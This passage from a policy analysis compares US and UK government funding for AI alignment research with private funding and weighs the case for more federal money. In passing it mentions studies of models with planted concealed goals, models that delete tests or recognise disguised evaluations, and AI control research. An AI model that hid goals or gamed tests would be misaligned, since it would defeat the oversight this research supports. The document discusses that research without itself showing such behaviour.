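| Middle scope | $12–32 million | $3–37 million | $93–249 million |

In the middle scope, the low estimate for the UK is about $3.0 million per trillion dollars of economic output, and the high estimate for the US is about $1.2 million. If both ranges are right, the UK spends at least two and a half times as much relative to the size of its economy. Based on the central guesses, it spends about 14 times as much. The UK's lead would disappear only if US spending were at the top of its range and less than 6% (£3.6 million) of the UK institute's budget were in the middle scope. The alignment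 grants alone probably account for most of that amount.

The comparison is still uneven because the US estimate covers several agencies, while the UK estimate covers only one institute. The UK estimate leaves out ordinary university grants from UKRI, defense research, and ARIA's own program on mathematical assurances for AI. Including them would increase the UK's lead.

### Did the change of name affect the money?

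The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute before the United States did, and made nearly the same change. On February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) explained that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His examples did not include misalignment. A reader of the letter and Lutnick's statement in June might have expected both institutes to neglect the subject.

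The UK institute opened its largest alignment program less than six months later. In December 2025, a minister said the reason for the program was the possible loss of control over advanced AI, according to Parallel Parliament. The government told the House of Lords in June 2026 that alignment was "something we are supporting in particular" (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*). In the United States, CAISI's funding maximum stayed at $10 million after the word "safety" was removed from its name, so the name explains little of the difference in funding between the two institutes. The name may still have mattered in other ways, such as to researchers deciding where to work.

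Budget rules are a better explanation. A British government with a majority in the House of Commons can normally pass the budget it proposes, and it sets departments' spending several years ahead, but Congress has not yet approved the requested increase for CAISI. The rules are only part of the explanation, though, since Congress could have given CAISI more in 2026 if enough members had wanted to.

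Support from the top of government also mattered. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, created the UK institute after a 2023 meeting with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It has kept its funding under two Labour prime ministers, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. The US institute lost its founding executive order when the presidency changed parties. A strategy based on an executive order is easier to reverse, but Starmer also had the power to close the UK institute and kept it open.

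Continuity of staff probably helped too. Ian Hogarth, who cofounded the institute, was still its chair in May 2026. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The management below them was less settled, with an interim director in May and, by November, two directors, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. But CAISI had three directors in four months, and a fund that takes half a year to choose projects is hard to run with that much turnover.

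The US and UK differ less in pay. The UK institute pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 (about $194,000), while most of the new posts in CAISI's 2027 request would pay $144,000 to $169,000. Neither can match what AI companies pay, and the Times reports that many of the UK institute's employees gave up packages worth millions.

These explanations are hard to separate when comparing only two countries. A prime minister's support, for example, helps an institute both get Treasury money and keep good staff. The two institutes also have different designs. The UK institute has run grant programs since its early years, while NIST budgeted only $0.8 million of CAISI's proposed increase for outside grants, so even a much better-funded CAISI might not have created a program like the Alignment Project.

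### What favors the United States

The US government can support alignment research through science budgets far larger than any single institute's. NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025. One percent of that would be nearly $10 million, about the high estimate for the UK's annual public contribution to alignment grants. NSF could shift that much without a new law, although nobody has shown that it has. NSF has also paid for lasting tools that researchers anywhere can build on, such as the Deep Inference Fabric. A British grant recipient could use the Fabric's software library to test a theory of concealed goals.

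The US also has an advantage in defense funding. DARPA's AI Forge offers up to $1.5 million per award in its first round, slightly more than the UK fund's usual limit of £1 million ($1.34 million). DARPA also plans regular competitions, while the UK fund has held one. Ten AI Forge awards a year at the maximum would cost more than the UK government's average annual contribution to its fund, though much of the money would go to robustness and other subjects outside the UK fund's scope.

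AI Forge's open-source rule also makes its policy on sharing results clearer than the UK fund's. The UK fund lets recipients own their inventions but takes a license to use them, and it decides on publication restrictions case by case. The New York Times notes that the UK institute also keeps much of its own research private, so it is closer to CAISI in openness than one might expect from its larger budget.

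## Arguments for and against more federal money

The US government probably committed about $11 million in fiscal year 2026 to research on misalignment, interpretability and the oversight of general-purpose models. Foundations and other private donors expect to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. Supporters of more federal money therefore have a better case when they point to needs that private funders are badly placed to meet, such as long university grants and tests that require classified information, than when they argue only that the field lacks money.

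### Proposals to raise funding

The Federation of American Scientists published the most detailed plan in June 2025, six weeks before the AI Action Plan. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) proposed that DARPA and NSF lead a consortium of agencies, universities and AI companies. The companies would contribute computing credits and access to their models. In return, they would get early access to the results and could use them commercially. AI Forge has much the same structure, though it is unclear whether the plan influenced DARPA.

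Kraprayoon also proposed an NSF fellowship costing about $40 million a year, roughly the high estimate for all federal spending in the middle scope. It would fund doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers, and other researchers hired for fixed terms to award small, fast grants. If Congress provided no new money, NSF could start with $5 million to $10 million, and agencies could move 5% to 10% of their AI research funds to assurance and security. That would be $210 million to $419 million of the 2025 total of $4.19 billion. Alignment might get only a small part, because Kraprayoon's priorities include protecting AI hardware and stored models from theft.

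NIST's supporters have mostly written joint letters to appropriators. In May 2025, Anthropic, Carnegie Mellon University and 22 other organizations asked for the extra $47.7 million that the Biden administration had sought for NIST's AI work (Public Knowledge, *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter*, 2025). ARI, which led the effort, mentioned the letter when it welcomed the 2026 appropriations bill (MacKenzie, *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*). But NIST's AI funding rose by $5 million that year, about a tenth of what the signatories wanted. Anthropic did not sign ARI's similar letter in April 2026.

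Members of Congress have also written letters, some mainly to oppose cuts. Representative Valerie Foushee objected to a proposed 43% cut to NIST for 2026 in *Foushee Letter to Restore STEM Research Funding Provide Transparency on PCAST*. That figure is consistent with a comparison to 2024, when NIST's budget included earmarks. Compared with 2025, the proposed cut was 28%.

OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISI permanent and give it "sufficient funding," but has not named a sum. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) also recommends faster hiring at competitive pay, access to classified computers, and authority for CAISI to give grants to academic centers and testing organizations. Under the proposal, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block them. If it missed a legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could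 release the model without penalty. Without enough money, CAISI might therefore fail to evaluate the models that most need testing.

In the same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged lawmakers to fund more testing and reject any requirement for government approval before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* criticizes OpenAI's plan for being much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure AI risks. Researchers still have to develop most of those measurements, and OpenAI leaves much of that work to the government.

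Several bills would create new ways to fund research without guaranteeing much for alignment. Representative Kevin Kiley's bill of December 2025 would have the National Academy of Sciences design a grant program for safe AI and propose a budget within a year, according to Congress.wiki's *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants*. Congress would then have to provide the money. PolicyRisk's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte for NSF prize competitions, which could accept outside money. Prizes could suit some alignment problems. For example, organizers could hide goals in a set of models and pay the team that found the most.

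### What foundations and companies spend

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and developing the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In September 2026 it expected to commit over $1 billion that year. The table lists other large funders from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide that the grantmaking platform Manifund updates regularly.

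| Funder | 2025, in millions of dollars | 2026, expected | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | Over 1,000 | Includes security and training |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | An estimate; the grants were not yet public |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Mostly advises other donors |
| Macroscopic | 30 | Up to 100 | 2026 figure includes other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | 100 | Focuses on Asia and Europe |
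| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Includes efforts to restrict AI |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Mostly academic research |

Manifund's full list of 13 funders adds up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Both totals overstate the amount of new money because some funds give to others on the list. The totals also include a lot of money for policy work and training.

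Two of Coefficient's grants probably exceed all federal spending in the middle scope. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies AI control. If Resolution's grant lasted five years, the two would come to about $67 million a year, compared with the high federal estimate of $37 million for 2026.

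There appear to be no reliable figures for companies' alignment spending. Olson's Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, includes a rough staff estimate that suggests safety work is tiny compared with work to make models more powerful. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives the count as about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. It is unclear what counts as safety work. But if each of these people cost $500,000 a year in pay and computing, which is probably a low guess, the four companies would spend about $190 million a year.

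Companies give much less to outside researchers. Four of them set up an AI Safety Fund in 2023 with help from philanthropists, and it has raised just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Manifund notes that the fund now seems to be winding down. Some companies also run fellowships that provide pay, mentors and computing, and participants usually publish their research (Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026)).

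### Would companies do the research anyway?

Like DARPA, Kraprayoon expects companies to neglect research with no quick commercial payoff, even if they fix failures that customers notice. Suppose AI purchasing agents from two companies interact in a way that empties a hospital's supply budget. Each company can blame the other, and a company that paid to study the problem would also help its competitor. Public funding makes sense for research like this because the benefits are widely shared.

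The case for more federal money is weaker where companies already share their results. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* tried to estimate that share from published papers. One commenter on the post noted that leading labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. Many of them do publish commercially useful safety work. A count of papers will therefore overstate safety's share of their research, but outsiders can read and build on some of the safety work. A federal program would add more by funding work that a company might not want to publish, such as evidence that its own safeguards fail.

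Companies also differ widely in how much they do on safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Free, published methods would make it cheaper for such companies to improve but would not give them an incentive to do so.

### Independence from the companies

Some foundations that fund research also have an interest in the results, because they have ties to AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's program on AI risks. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba calls for independent institutions to evaluate models, but researchers who hope for another grant from the foundation may still hesitate to publish damaging results about OpenAI. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it donates the shares to a malaria charity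 so that its policy grants do not depend on the companies' value.

The federal government has its own interests, since it wants the public and the military to adopt AI and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation for testing. The administration also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews, so a larger CAISI budget might not produce more independent findings that the public can read. The argument from independence supports NSF grants to universities more strongly than a bigger CAISI, because professors can ordinarily publish without asking the agency.

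### Trained researchers and classified threats

Universities train most of the researchers that companies and institutes later hire, and a doctoral student typically needs about five years of support. Private programs are often shorter or less dependable. Google's student and fellowship programs place people on research teams for several months, according to Campus Technology. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the program, Manifund reports. Half of the $40 million fellowship that Kraprayoon proposed would support 200 doctoral students at $100,000 each per year.

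That benefit depends on the kind of grant, and AI Forge's one-year projects are too short to provide it. Many graduates would also join AI companies, although that is not a waste if they work on safety there.

The strongest argument that the government has a unique role is that it has secret knowledge. OpenAI points out that no company can match the government's access to classified intelligence or its expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense. When Energy Department laboratories tested Claude models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, they needed people who knew which answers were dangerous, and a foundation could not have bought that knowledge.

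Most of this work, however, is about misuse. Researchers don't need state secrets to find out whether a model deletes tests or conceals a goal. The argument is more relevant to alignment when an AI agent handles classified material, because only cleared staff can watch the agent do its real job. It supports more money for CAISI and the national laboratories but has little bearing on university grants.

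### What university teams can do without frontier models

A skeptic could fairly ask what universities would do with more money when companies hold the best models. Universities can do a good deal with open models, including the concealed-goal team's tests of whether auditors can find a goal the team has planted. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes a competition of this kind, in which teams must detect deceptive behavior they don't know about in advance. Manifund reports that Schmidt is running it with David Bau and the Deep Inference Fabric. A tool that fails this test is unlikely to work on a more capable model. If a tool passes, a company could try it on its own systems.

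Some useful research needs very little computing power. When OpenAI supported the UK's Alignment Project, it said that AI labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of inquiry, and it encouraged independent teams to pursue conceptual and theoretical work. It also said that research requiring frontier models and large amounts of computing power is often difficult for outsiders. Outsiders do face this difficulty, though OpenAI also has an interest in keeping that work for itself.

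Open models are least useful for studying behavior that appears only in the most capable systems. If an agent must be very capable to recognize a well-disguised test, experiments on weaker agents may miss this behavior. Federal money can buy hardware for such research, and the 2026 appropriations bill included $30 million for a shared national computing program, according to MacKenzie. But federal money can't make a company reveal a model's internal activity. AI Forge's offer of model access may help, and agencies could also make research access a condition of their contracts with AI companies.

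### Slow awards and changing priorities

Twelve days after its first conversation about the idea, Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, whereas an NSF review alone commonly takes half a year. Agencies may also have to wait for money that Congress has already provided. Gates and Szakal's timeline for NIST, for example, includes an executive-branch review of the agency's 2026 spending plan. In September 2026, the Business for Federal Research Funding Coalition's *Letter to Appropriations Committee on Upcoming CR FY27 Funding* (2026) warned of delays in releasing approved money and a decline in new awards, especially at NSF.

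The coalition wants Congress to cap agencies' use of multi-year awards, which commit all of a grant's money in the first year. The White House recommended funding grants this way in its July 2026 research memo. With $9 million, NSF could start ten $900,000 grants that way, or 30 if it committed only the first $300,000 of each. The cap would help more teams start now, but they would be more exposed to later budget cuts.

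Kraprayoon proposes avoiding slow reviews by using NSF's EAGER and RAPID grants, which program officers can approve without outside reviewers. Kraprayoon cites a figure that more than 10% of projects in an earlier NSF program of small exploratory grants produced transformative results, but there is no comparison with ordinary grants. Private funders can be slow too. Schmidt had planned to decide on two AI safety competitions by the end of the summer but had announced no winners by November 1, according to Manifund.

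Changing priorities are a more serious problem for federal funding. The White House included interpretability in its research memo for 2027 but not in the one for 2028. The administration also wants to cut NSF's budget by more than half while it expands the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. NSF and the Energy Department cannot simply replace each other because they serve different roles in science, one expert told Tech Policy Press for *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*.

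Foundations also change their funding plans. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024 and only $1.2 million in 2025, then closed in August 2026. Another foundation announced $20 million a year for AI safety that, according to Manifund, seems never to have materialized. Congress has so far rejected the deepest proposed cuts to NSF. A field supported by both government and foundations has more secure funding than one that depends on either alone, particularly when a single foundation provides more than half of the private money.

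### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some alignment research helps developers build more powerful systems. For example, a tool that shows why a coding agent gives up on hard problems could help a company train a more persistent one. People who want to slow AI development may see that effect as a reason not to fund the tool, but it is closer to a benefit for the White House, which wants the country to use AI more fully.

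A common argument for public research strengthens the worry that federal money would also advance AI capabilities. In the University of Chicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority*, Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann credit federally funded research with laying the groundwork for ChatGPT, AlphaFold and self-driving cars. They also cite annual returns of 25% to 40% on federal research. If they are right, public money has done a lot to make AI more capable. The figures are weak evidence of the value of another $10 million for alignment, because they cover federal research as a whole.

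Such a sum would probably have little effect on capabilities. By Olson's count, the four companies have more than 10,000 employees who do not work full-time on safety, and a few dozen university researchers would add little to their efforts. But those researchers would also add little to safety unless they chose subjects that companies neglect. Agencies could favor projects with a low risk of speeding up AI, such as tests for deception, over general methods for making agents more reliable.

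### Money, people or access to models?

More federal funding will help only if researchers lack money. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, argued in May that what the field lacks is people who can judge proposals and recruit founders. A new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually sit unused for another year. In September, Coefficient still described staff time as its main limit.

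A commenter who has sometimes helped another fund choose grants was unconvinced, and named five organizations that could each make good use of an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that a good organization may be waiting for a review, or may be trying to reduce its dependence on Coefficient. The second reason supports federal grants even when private money is plentiful, because an organization cannot diversify its funding if nearly all of that money comes from one source.

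Small projects seem to have a simpler problem, a shortage of money. A grant round run by grantmaking.ai, a new program at Manifund, received 581 applications and gave its entire $1 million to 33 projects, though reviewers had endorsed 91. At the average grant of about $30,000, funding another 58 projects would have cost less than $1.8 million. The applicants who missed out may have found money elsewhere.

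Agencies could use their own grant competitions to learn whether the field is short of money or people. If reviewers scored every proposal before they knew the budget, a long list of strong but unfunded projects would suggest a shortage of money. If good proposals ran out before the money did, or winning teams could not fill their posts, that would suggest a shortage of people. To test how much access to a company's model internals helps research, an agency could assign access by lottery among approved teams and compare the winners' results with those of teams using open models.

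Current evidence suggests that large organizations are short of experienced people, new projects are short of money, and researchers who study the internals of frontier models need more access to them. A bigger grant budget would directly solve only the shortage of money. Kraprayoon's proposal to hire researchers as temporary grantmakers would help with the shortage of experienced people, since NSF would gain staff who can judge alignment proposals. Access depends on what the companies will agree to, and agencies may secure more of it through their purchasing power than through research grants.
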